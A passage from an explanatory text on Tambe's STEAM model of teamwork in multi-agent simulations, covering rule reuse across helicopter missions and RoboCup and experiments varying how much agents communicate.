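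The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint intentions, because STEAM also added ways to monitor roles, repair plans and decide when to communicate. Tambe also doesn't report how often each version failed. Nick Jennings, who built a system for managing electricity transport, made a more direct comparison. According to Grosz and Kraus, he compared agents that had an explicit model of joint intention with agents that didn't. The results suggest that agents waste less work if they tell the group when they can't keep a commitment.

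Even a clean test could show only that these structures are sufficient for a certain kind of coordination. Tambe estimates that programmers could reproduce STEAM's communication in the attack mission with special-purpose rules, though they might need more than a hundred. Someone who saw only the helicopters' movements and messages might not know whether STEAM or the special-purpose rules controlled them. For the same reason, a program that coordinates through joint intentions isn't evidence that chimpanzees or people do.

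The general model saves programmers work. STEAM had 283 rules, and Tambe reused all of them for a second team of up to 16 transport and escort helicopters. When military experts wanted the attack helicopters to avoid enemy vehicles on their route, the programmers had to write the new manoeuvres, but they needed to add only one condition to make the team abandon its old flight plan together. This suggests that a planning creature might benefit from a general capacity for shared intention partly because it wouldn't have to learn a separate rule for every way a joint activity can go wrong.

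STEAM was harder to transfer to simulated football, where Tambe reused only 38% of the rules. The players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed, for example to complete a pass, so they couldn't use the rules for responding to failures. In *Using an Explicit Model of Teamwork in RoboCup*, Tambe, Adibi and colleagues report that their team still came third of more than 30 in the simulation league of the first RoboCup, an international robot football tournament, in August 1997. The result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the teams also differed in the skills of their individual players.

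### How much partners need to tell each other

In another set of experiments, Tambe kept the model of teamwork the same and varied how much the pilots communicated. A "balanced" team sent a message about the end of a team activity only if

*τ* × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>

Here *τ* is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the cost of their carrying on without knowing, and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message, including the risk that an enemy will intercept it. If there is an 80% chance that the others don't know and *C*<sub>mt</sub> is 10, the expected cost of silence is 8, so a message with a cost of 1 is worth sending. In practice, STEAM used only rough values such as low, medium and high.

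Tambe ran teams of four attack helicopters under six sets of conditions that varied in such things as visibility and the penalty for sending messages. A "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team did so only when the penalty for poor coordination was high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one. The reckless team never completed it. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because a pilot didn't send a message that the others needed.

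The transport mission had a different result. When everything went to schedule, the reckless team completed it with only one or two messages. Tambe then made the transport helicopters arrive late to meet their escorts. The balanced team adapted, but the reckless team no longer performed properly. These are only a few simulated scenarios, but they suggest that partners who have settled their roles in advance can manage with very little communication until something happens that they didn't plan for.
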